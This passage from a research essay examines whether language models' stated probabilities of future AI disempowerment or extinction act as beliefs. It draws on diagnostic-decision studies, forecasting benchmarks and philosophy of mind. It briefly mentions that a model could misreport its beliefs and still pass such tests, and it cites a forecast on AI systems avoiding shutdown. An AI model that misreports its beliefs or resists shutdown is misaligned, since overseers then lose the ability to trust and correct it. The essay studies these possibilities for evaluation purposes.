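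Monotonicity is simple when there are two options: as the stated probability rises, the model should never become less likely to diagnose the disease. A third option, such as deferring the decision, complicates this, because deferrals may become more common and then rarer again. Let $d_a$ be how much better action $a$ is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy, and $q_a(p)$ how often the model chooses it when it states the probability $p$. Then

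$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

should rise with $p$ whenever the choices change. If $d_a$ is 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "ill", a model that chooses "healthy" 80 percent of the time and defers 20 percent of the time scores 0.1. One that always defers scores 0.5. The researcher doesn't need to know how the model values the actions, because the test looks for any set of values that makes the sum rise.

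The sufficiency condition is not enough on its own. A model that states random numbers and makes random choices would meet it, since its choices carry no information about the patients. Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the choices could have come from a roughly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities. "Roughly" allows for randomness, caution and a preference for some default policy. They regard a pass only as a failure to disprove the stated belief, because a sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

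### Four diagnostic settings

They tested the conditions on heart disease and diabetes, using real patient data, and on fever and colic in children, using probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each setting had 200 cases with five repetitions. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows the percentage by which prediction error fell when the researchers added a model's choice to its stated probability. If the stated probability already contained all the predictive information in the choice, the reduction would be about zero.

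| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18 | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Colic | 6 | 7 | −3 | 11 |
| Fever | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A more sensitive statistical test found that the choices in all 16 combinations contained some information missing from the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues conclude that this shortfall is small for the strongest models. The averages support this, at 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. On heart disease, however, the stronger models' stated probabilities also left out a good deal.

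Noise may explain part of the shortfall. When a model gave a probability for the same patient five times, its answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. A noisy stated probability loses information that a separate choice can still contain, even if both come from the same belief. Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match how often patients were really ill did not solve the problem. The invented case shows why recalibration can't be expected to solve it, since the 30 percent in that case was already calibrated.

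The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, the choices clearly shifted in the right direction across the whole range of stated probabilities. In six others, the data were also consistent with no shift in some part of the range. In the last, Llama 4 Scout on fever, the choices showed a small shift in the wrong direction.

The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities satisfied a version of the law of total probability on the same cases. Models that did well on the choice tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so the two kinds of test seem to measure different things. A model could act on each of its probabilities even though they contradict one another, or it could have coherent probabilities and never use them to make choices.

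### One number behind sixteen answers

Because a model's reports are noisy, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer one number for each case from several of the model's answers instead of treating any single answer as its belief. They then test whether that number predicts the model's other answers. This fits the interpretationist view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing beliefs to it.

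They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Nine models answered 16 prompts about every case:

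| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | A number, a range, or a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 10 percent |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 9 times as costly as screening a healthy patient |
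| Bet | 4 | Win 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

Anyone who only wants the best average result should treat the last three examples as equivalent and say yes whenever the probability is above 10 percent. If $r$ replaces 9, the switching point is $1/(r+1)$. The four versions of each prompt put it at 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent. If the inferred probability for a patient is 12 percent, the model should therefore say yes when the switching point is 5 or 10 percent and no when it is 20 or 33.3 percent.

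Real answers are not that tidy, so Smolin and Wilder let the chance of a yes rise gradually with the inferred number $z$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

$\beta$ must be positive, and a larger value makes the switch sharper. With $\beta = 3$ and a switching point of 10 percent, the model's answer is yes 65 percent of the time when $z$ is 12 percent and 92 percent of the time when $z$ is 20 percent.

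To test the idea, they estimated $z$ for new cases from the three probability reports alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. These predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not improve the predictions.

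In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of prompt that specify a switching point and used it to predict choices on the third. For example, they fitted it to thresholds and costs, then predicted bets. They had no examples of the model betting, so they had to work out from the odds where it should switch. They also fitted the formula in two domains and applied it to the third, and then left out a kind of prompt and a domain at the same time. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

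In the best models, a single directly stated probability predicted choices over 90 percent as well as the probability inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models' decisions also followed their inferred probabilities to some extent, but often did not change at the stated switching points. Many of these models required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, which is a framing effect or possibly risk aversion.

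All the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold. The match between a model's stated probability and its choice might depend on that step. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on 200 cases that stated how bad each kind of mistake would be. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. With written reasoning, this fell to between 5 and 8 percent for three of the models but remained much higher for the other three.

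### Branching a conversation

If the written reasoning matters that much, two conversations with the same model may lead to different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. They had each model reason about a case five times without asking for a number, then copied each piece of reasoning into five new conversations and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

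They then generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and posed all 16 prompts after each one. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped predict decisions that followed another, so much of what a model acts on is shared across conversations. But predictions were generally better, and sometimes far better, when the answers and decisions followed the same reasoning.

In any test on end states, if a researcher asks for the probability of disempowerment in one session and for policy advice in another, the two answers may disagree because the model reasoned differently each time. Branching rules out that explanation. The model reasons about disempowerment once, and the researcher then asks one copy of the conversation for a probability and another for advice. Comparing the same probability with advice that followed different reasoning shows how much of the agreement comes from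 the model itself rather than from the shared reasoning.

### What carries over to 2100

Nobody can test sufficiency on end states, because the test has to compare choices with outcomes. Monotonicity and the single-number test don't need outcomes, but they do need many cases with different probabilities. There is only one future, so researchers can't compare cases the way concordance compares one patient with another.

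The cases could be invented scenarios. The researcher would write 500 short briefings about the world in 2040, varying details such as the number of serious AI accidents, whether a treaty is in force and how much of the economy runs without human supervision. For each briefing, the model would give its probability of permanent disempowerment by 2100 and make the decisions. With 16 prompts per briefing, this would take 8,000 requests and cost about 85 dollars per model at the average price Kauk paid. Longer prompts and answers would cost more.

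The briefings would also differ in how alarming they sound, so a model could pass the test for the wrong reason. If it simply recommended more caution after a more frightening text, a single number would predict its answers well, but that number would measure alarm. Prompts with stated thresholds help distinguish alarm from probability. Alarm has no scale in percent, so it doesn't determine whether a model should say yes at a 10 percent threshold and no at 20. If the decisions switch close to the stated thresholds, in kinds of prompt that the researcher didn't use for fitting, the number that predicts them works like a probability.

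A threshold prompt such as "Recommend the safeguard if the probability is at least 10 percent" is almost the same question as "What is the probability?", so agreement between the two answers is little evidence that stated probabilities predict choices. Choices that depend on the probability without mentioning it provide more evidence, but they are harder to interpret because the model's values also affect them.

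### Why bets on extinction fail

Bets, the traditional way to measure how strongly people believe something, don't work for extinction. A ticket that pays 1 dollar if humans die out is worth nothing, because nobody will be there to spend the dollar. Someone who considers extinction 50 percent likely should still sell such tickets for a cent each, so the price doesn't measure the seller's belief. The Dutch books in the consistency tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone wanting the money.

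The payment can be reversed, so that the person who expects extinction gets 100 dollars now and pays back a larger sum in 2100 if humans survive. With a yearly interest rate $i$ and a probability of extinction $p$, the fair repayment after 74 years is

$$\frac{100\,(1+i)^{74}}{1-p}$$

At 3 percent interest, this is 938 dollars if $p$ is 5 percent and 990 dollars if $p$ is 10 percent. At 3.1 percent interest, with $p$ still at 5 percent, it is 1,008 dollars. A small disagreement about interest rates therefore changes the amount more than doubling the risk of extinction does.

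Language models also have no money to win or lose. A researcher could offer them points, as Smolin and Wilder did, but a model might turn down a bet that would win it 19 points if humans went extinct because it correctly reasons that the points would then be worthless, or because its developers trained it not to treat mass death as a game. Bets on permanent disempowerment or collapse are only slightly better, since money might be worth little in those futures too.

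### Dividing a research budget

Advice on spending avoids these problems, because the money does its work before the outcome. Imagine a fund with 100 million dollars for two research programmes, one to prevent disempowerment (B) and one to prevent an unrecovered collapse of civilisation (C). The prompt says that each doubling of a programme's budget removes the same share of the risk it addresses, and that this share is equal for both. If $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the model's probabilities and $v_B$ and $v_C$ are how bad it considers each outcome, the best budgets $x_B$ and $x_C$ satisfy

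$$\frac{x_B}{x_C} = \frac{p_B\,v_B}{p_C\,v_C}$$

The invented model's list gives disempowerment 10 percent and collapse 5 percent, so the model should recommend splitting the money two to one if it rates them equally bad. But it would recommend the same split if it rated them equally likely and disempowerment twice as bad, so a single budget isn't enough to separate its probabilities from its values.

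One way around this is to compare budgets before and after a piece of news. Suppose the model considers a working treaty on dangerous AI three times as likely in futures that end in collapse as in futures that end in disempowerment. News of the treaty should then cut the ratio of $p_B$ to $p_C$ to a third. The values cancel out as long as the news doesn't change them, so the ratio of the budgets should also fall to a third. In percent of the money for disempowerment research:

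| | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes equally bad | 67 | 40 |
| Disempowerment twice as bad | 80 | 57 |

A second way is to keep the end state the same and vary its cause. If four programmes cost the same and each would halve the risk from a different one of the four causes in Kauk's survey, the severity of the catastrophe makes no difference to their ranking. Models usually named loss of control as the most likely cause, so they should usually rank that programme first. If they did not, the cause they named would have little effect on their advice. A model's values could still affect its ranking, for example if it dislikes the surveillance that one programme requires, so the descriptions should be similar and bland.

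Rankings and ratios show only relative probabilities. To measure the level, the researcher has to offer a safeguard and vary its price. If buying it unnecessarily costs $c_1$, and going without it when it was needed costs $c_2$, the model should buy whenever its probability is at least

$$p^{*} = \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}$$

A model that gives disempowerment a 10 percent probability should buy when $c_2$ is 20 times $c_1$, because the threshold is then 4.8 percent. It should decline when $c_2$ is 5 times $c_1$, because the threshold is then 16.7 percent. A model that treats disempowerment as infinitely bad might buy at every price. The researcher could recognise such a model if its choices also stayed the same when the briefings changed its stated probability.

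The prompt has to state these costs, and stating them can change the model's answer. In the study of small models, Yamin and colleagues found that when a prompt included costs and asked for an immediate answer, stated probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond what noise explained, even though the evidence had not changed. When the prompt left out one or both costs, the models correctly identified what was missing or present in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Training made the probabilities more stable and the models better at identifying missing costs. But on kinds of payoff not covered in training, models that answered without reasoning still contradicted their own probabilities in 16 to 43 percent of decisions. A long-run test should therefore ask for the probability in a conversation that mentions no costs, then again next to the decision.

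A strange choice can have several explanations, even when the researcher knows what the model believes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity and inferred from its moves which positions it valued. They then calculated how much worse its moves were than the best ones given those beliefs and values. This gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it reasoned first. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it. Similarly, a model that recommends a poor budget may have a sensible probability but fail to use it.

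The method would be hard to apply to end states. Okcu and colleagues had 3,194 decisions in a world whose rules they knew exactly, yet the values they inferred predicted only 45 percent of moves in new positions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions. If the data were only a few dozen pieces of policy advice, many combinations of beliefs and values would fit them.

### Choices in a prompt are also text

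A sceptic can object that these tests only compare one piece of text, "10 percent", with another, "Give 67 million to the first programme". The model loses nothing if its advice is bad, and training could have taught it to give advice that sounds consistent with its stated probabilities.

The objection describes the outputs correctly, but the tests don't assume that choices are a special kind of output. They check whether answers to very different prompts, given in separate conversations, depend on a common factor. If each prompt produced its answer independently, one number per case could not predict 13 decisions, including some from a kind of prompt that the researchers left out of the fitting. The tests don't establish whether that common factor should be called a belief.

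Some evidence also suggests that a model's confidence helps cause its choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option not to answer. In the second round, the models declined more often on questions they had answered with less confidence in the first. The researchers then changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction that distinguishes its more confident answers from its less confident ones. Increasing the model's confidence made it decline less often, and reducing its confidence made it decline more often.

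These were factual questions, such as who won a certain award in 2010. A model's confidence about a fact may depend on how well it remembers the fact, but it has no memory of future events. To repeat the experiment on forecasts, researchers would look for a direction that raises the stated probability of disempowerment, then check whether steering the model along it also makes the model allocate more money to preventing disempowerment. If the stated probability rose but the allocation stayed the same, the two would probably have separate origins.

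Text and action are harder to separate for AI agents, because software carries out the commands they write. A researcher could have an agent run a simulated foundation for many rounds, giving it news between grants and never mentioning probabilities. The researcher would set each grant's cost and effects, infer the probabilities that best explain the agent's spending, and compare them with those the agent states when asked in a separate copy of the conversation.

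## What success on nearer questions can show

A forecaster who has been right about many past questions earns some trust on questions that are still open. Nobody can score a model's forecast for 2100 yet, but if its forecasts for next month prove accurate, perhaps its 10 percent probability of permanent disempowerment deserves some weight too.

This argument from track record assumes that the same knowledge and method produce both near and long-run forecasts, which isn't always true. A weather service predicts tomorrow's rain from measurements of today's air, which stop being useful after a couple of weeks. The average temperature in 2100 depends on greenhouse gas emissions and how the climate responds to them, so a good record on rain gives little reason to trust the service's figure for 2100. Similarly, a language model can answer a question about next month by looking up how often such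 events have happened and adjusting for the latest news, but human extinction has no past frequency to look up.

A good record also doesn't show where the 10 percent came from. A model might forecast elections expertly and still have copied its figure for disempowerment from a survey. If it would forecast elections equally well whether it copied the figure or derived it from a worked-out view, its election record doesn't help anyone tell which it did. A bad record is more informative, because if a model misjudges the next year, there is little reason to trust its forecasts for the next 74.

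### The Brier score

Most forecasting tests use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is $q$, the expected score for a forecast of $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can't influence the first term, and the second is smallest when $p$ equals $q$.

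But mistakes about small probabilities barely affect the score. Answering 60 percent when the true probability is 50 percent adds 0.01 to the expected score. Answering 5 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent adds only 0.0024, although it inflates the odds about fiftyfold. A forecaster could therefore rank near the top of a leaderboard while greatly overestimating the probability of every rare disaster.

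### How well AI systems forecast now

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of a system's score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from "market" questions, which FRI takes from prediction platforms. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and combines forecasts from several models.

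Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds a separate contest between a team of its ten Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores for each season. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
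| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have nearly caught up as a team, although four of the ten Pros still beat every single bot in the summer.

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, and on September 5, 2026 an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. How impressive a Cup ranking is also depends on which entrants are counted. In the spring, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd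 out of 1,130. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that only 54 forecasters had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, has criticized the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone, though teams usually do better, and they rarely updated their answers. FRI acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

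A more serious problem for the argument from track record is that systems can see the market price when they answer a market question. Good Judgment cites an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared every ForecastBench entrant with a forecaster who simply repeats the price. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did clearly better after a correction for testing 527 forecasters. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the price would pass a 5 percent test by luck. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the price either, so this doesn't prove that the bots are worse than people. But a system that gets its score by staying close to a good price has no comparable price to follow when the question is about end states.

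The questions also resolve soon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in March 2026 that the resolved questions mostly had the shortest horizons. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring contest, in which bots answered 297 scored questions about events between January and May. Forecasting skill fades even over months. The Hindustan Times cites research from 2015 in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away about as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a real advantage, but 300 days is about 1 percent of the time left until the end of 2100.

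The models that Kauk surveyed also differ from the systems that earned these records. Kauk's models answered without web access, while the tournament winners search, compare sources and combine several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with FRI's researchers, estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems. Even so, anyone who cites a tournament in support of a long-run estimate should take the estimate from the system that competed.

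### Leaked answers

Researchers can test a model's forecasts without waiting for results by running a backtest, in which the model forecasts events that happened after its training data ends. The researchers already know the outcomes but the model isn't supposed to, and the main danger is that information about them reaches it anyway.

Search engines can reveal the answer to a forecasting question even when a researcher restricts the search to pages from before a certain date, because websites update old articles and later events may affect which articles rank highly. Chandak and colleagues therefore replaced live search with monthly snapshots of news sites and excluded articles from the last month before a question resolved. The question itself can also reveal the answer, since whoever writes it from a news report already knows the outcome. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions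 with a model, more than 40 percent of those selected still contained hints of the answer, even though the instructions had warned against it. Training on the uncorrected questions made a model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

A test of GPT-5.4 shows how much leakage can matter. The model had to name the month in which each of a set of scientific results appeared, all after its training data ends. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.24 without search and 0.31 when it could search only for material from before that point. With unrestricted search, which could find the published result, it scored 0.75. A backtest with a faulty date filter would produce a score between the last two, and the gain from leaked results would be mistaken for foresight.

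The safest way to avoid contamination from training data is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ForecastBench's results, notes that this design rules such contamination out. Researchers then have to wait for the outcomes, so most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly.

### Forecasting science

The figures for GPT-5.4 come from CUSP, a test of whether models can predict scientific advances. CUSP is more relevant to end states than most tournaments are, because the long-run future depends heavily on what science makes possible. Wu, Lu and colleagues built it from 4,760 results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026 (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). Six models predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date, which of four approaches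 would achieve it, and when it would happen. They also proposed an approach of their own. The table shows results for advances made after each model's training data ends.

| Task | Range across the six models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the approach that worked | 43% to 79% correct | 25% |
| Say whether the advance will happen | 45% to 53% correct | 50% |
| Name the month (median error) | 4 to 26 months too late | – |

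The models could describe a good deal about how a problem might be solved, but seemed unable to predict whether anyone would solve it. This is worrying for long-run forecasts because a model could explain convincingly how a catastrophe would unfold, yet be unable to estimate how likely it is.

The yes-or-no result is weaker than it looks, though. To get questions with the answer "no", the researchers altered the claims in published abstracts, for example by adding a condition. The abstract doesn't support the altered claim, but someone may still have achieved the result. Even with unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 got only 60 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 96 percent of the multiple-choice ones. Wu and colleagues give an example of the model overlooking an added condition, so careless reading is part of the explanation. Some of the official answers may also be wrong.

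The late dates have a similar weakness. CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that each of a hundred advances is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2024 to 2033. The best single guess for each is about the end of 2028, but only the early arrivals get into the test, so every guess looks too late. A few questions avoid this problem because Wu and colleagues fixed them in advance. In April 2026 the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI systems that operate computers, was 79.6 percent. It passed 83 percent in May, earlier than all the models had predicted.

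In a smaller comparison, people and GPT-4o received the same background material on 100 advances in AI. The people answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5 percent. But GPT-4o was already an old model, and the people answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but they may not always have noticed when they already knew an outcome.

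CUSP also has a "time capsule" of forecasts that can't be scored yet. All six models expected global carbon dioxide emissions to be higher in 2027 than in 2025, but they disagreed about how steep the rise would be, and LLaMA 3.3's forecast was the highest. They differed much more about AI. In April 2026, the record for systems without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was 56.8 percent. For October 2027, DeepSeek R1 predicted 62 percent and GPT-5.4 predicted 74, so GPT-5.4 expected more than three times as much progress. DeepSeek R1 also predicted 64 percent for April 2027, six months earlier. A record can't fall, so its two forecasts contradict each other, just as a lower probability of extinction by 2100 than by 2050 would.

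By contrast, the models in Kauk's survey gave fairly similar estimates of existential risk. If those estimates followed from expectations about AI progress, models that disagree so much about the next 18 months should probably disagree more about the risk. However, the two studies used different sets of models, and nobody seems to have asked the same models both questions.

### What happened to people's forecasts

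Human forecasters have had longer than language models to build a record. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they exchanged arguments for months and forecast both nearer events and extinction. Their median forecasts for extinction through AI by 2100 were 3 percent (AI experts) and 0.38 percent (superforecasters). By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall.

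So the resolved questions give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Comparing the groups also doesn't show whether the more accurate individuals in each had given higher or lower estimates. Even a clear relationship between individuals' accuracy and their estimates would be hard to interpret, because there were only 38 questions and many were on related subjects.

For questions that won't resolve, FRI also used a substitute for accuracy called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of extinction through AI at only 0.088 percent. Reciprocal scores correlate somewhat with accuracy on short-range questions, but they also favour people who are good at judging what their peers think, and the whole group could be wrong.

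The superforecasters did less well on questions about AI itself. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary summary, reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI advances that then occurred, while the experts gave 24.6 percent. This measure favors forecasters who expect a lot of progress, because it covers only outcomes that happened. Someone who gave every possible advance 100 percent would get a perfect result. Still, Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Its example is the 5 percent chance they gave, earlier in the summer of 2026, that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Starting from how often something has happened and adjusting a little works well in most fields, but it may fail for AI, on which much of the long-run future could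 depend.

By the superforecasters' own figures, learning that they had been wrong about the speed of AI would raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 to about 1 percent at most. In a follow-up survey, they put it at 0.225 percent, and at 1 percent if human-level or transformative AI arrived by 2070. Even 1 percent is only a third of the experts' 3 percent, which suggests that the two groups also disagree about how dangerous such AI would be.

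There is little evidence on longer horizons. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of forecasts over 25 years as the one encouraging exception, and adds that the study is evidence only about human forecasters.

### Linking indicators

Some near-term events bear on the long-run estimate more directly than a general track record does. A linking indicator is an event that resolves fairly soon and whose outcome should change a forecaster's probability for an end state. FRI looked for such indicators in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and searching for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

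The two groups disagreed about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public gave AI risk after GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

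The question that most reduced the expected disagreement between the two sides was whether ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, leaving about 95 percent of the disagreement. The two sides were closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause severe harm, including large falls in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. The median estimate was 30 percent among sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned. Much of their dispute is apparently about how soon and how completely things would go wrong, which events before 2030 can't settle.

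A single indicator can shift the odds between two worldviews. Suppose some striking advance in AI autonomy has a 60 percent chance of happening by 2030 under one worldview and a 20 percent chance under another, and an observer considers both worldviews equally plausible. If the advance happens, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first worldview, a probability of 75 percent. If 2030 passes without it, the odds for the first worldview become 0.40 to 0.80, or 1 to 2, and its probability falls to 33 percent.

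That is a fair amount to learn from one event. But the advance is evidence about the speed of progress, and a worldview also includes a view of how dangerous the result would be. The next table splits the first worldview in two (all figures invented):

| Worldview | Weight before | Chance it gave the advance | Weight after | Its probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, dangerous | 25% | 60% | 37.5% | 20% |
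| Fast progress, manageable | 25% | 60% | 37.5% | 1% |
| Slow progress | 50% | 20% | 25% | 0.1% |

If the worldviews' own estimates stay fixed, the observer's overall probability of catastrophe rises from 5.3 to 7.9 percent. The relative probability of the dangerous and manageable versions does not change, because the advance was equally likely under both. To tell them apart, the observer would need an indicator on which their predictions differ, such as whether AI systems with more autonomy cause more serious accidents.

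More indicators help only if they provide separate evidence. Five advances with the same likelihood ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by 243 if they were independent. If a single breakthrough in training produced all five, together they would raise the odds little more than one would alone. Some of the experts behind Astral Codex Ten's account use the same reasoning to defend forecasters, arguing that the forecasters' misses on AI since 2022 may amount to one large mistake.

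The method requires a language model to make conditional forecasts: how likely the indicator is under each worldview, and how the long-run estimate should change afterwards. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI found about a year before the post that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. FRI's researchers also told the blog that when a user tells a forecasting system to adopt the outlook of people who expect very fast AI progress, it raises its estimates for everything to do with AI without really working out what the outlook implies. Forecasts made that way would give nearly every AI advance a high probability, so an advance that happened would seem to support the outlook whether or not the outlook really predicted it.

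A study of models' own records would be simpler. A researcher could ask Kauk's 241 models to estimate existential risk and to forecast a few dozen AI indicators whose results are due within a year, then check whether the more accurate forecasters had given higher or lower risk estimates. The comparison would have to be among models of similar price, because expensive models gave higher risk estimates in Kauk's data and are probably better forecasters in general. Without that control, accuracy and high risk estimates would be correlated even if accuracy about the next year had no bearing on a model's risk estimate.

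## What would make a stated probability a belief

Suppose a model's answers about end states are coherent, change by the right amounts in response to news, and agree with its advice. Whether the model then believes that permanent human disempowerment has a 10 percent chance depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Belief as a way to predict behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has the belief and acts rationally on it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to ChatGPT, and Smolin and Wilder start from their definition. The best argument for the view is that we already work out what other people believe from what they say and do, and people did this successfully long before anyone could scan a brain.

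"Well enough" should mean better than a simpler description does. We can predict what a thermostat will do by assuming it believes the room is cold, but "it switches on below 19 degrees" predicts just as much and is simpler. For a language model, the simpler description is "it writes 10 percent whenever someone asks about AI risk". This predicts the model's answer to Kauk's question as well as attributing a belief would. But only attributing a belief predicts that the model will buy a safeguard if it is worth buying at any risk above 5 percent and decline it if the threshold is 17 percent, or that news of an accident will raise its estimate to 25 percent.

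By this standard, the most capable models have beliefs about kidney disease and Werewolf players, because one number per case predicted their decisions well. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. Nobody has collected comparable data on end states.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that people's habit of describing chatbots as having beliefs is some reason to think they do, provided that belief requires nothing metaphysically demanding. It urges more caution about consciousness. The habit proves little by itself, because people also talk about what a weather app thinks.

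### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists want to know what produces the behaviour. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, they require an internal state that carries information, can cause behaviour, has content that could be true or false, and plays a certain role in the system.

Suppose a model's forecasts, budgets and reactions to news happen to be consistent, but separate mechanisms produce them. An interpretationist would say that the model has a belief, whereas a representationalist would say that it doesn't, because no common state lies behind the answers. The difference matters in practice because the mechanisms might produce inconsistent answers to a new kind of question. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

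*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What the internal state must do | What this means for end states |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Distinguish true from false sentences on subjects the model should know | Nobody can check it on 2100 |
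| Coherence | Nearly obey the laws of probability, cover combined sentences and give the same result for paraphrases | "Extinct" and "not extinct" should add up to 100 percent |
| Uniformity | Encode truth in the same way on different subjects | A method that reads beliefs about cities should also read forecasts |
| Use | Help determine what the model writes | Changing the state should change forecasts and advice |

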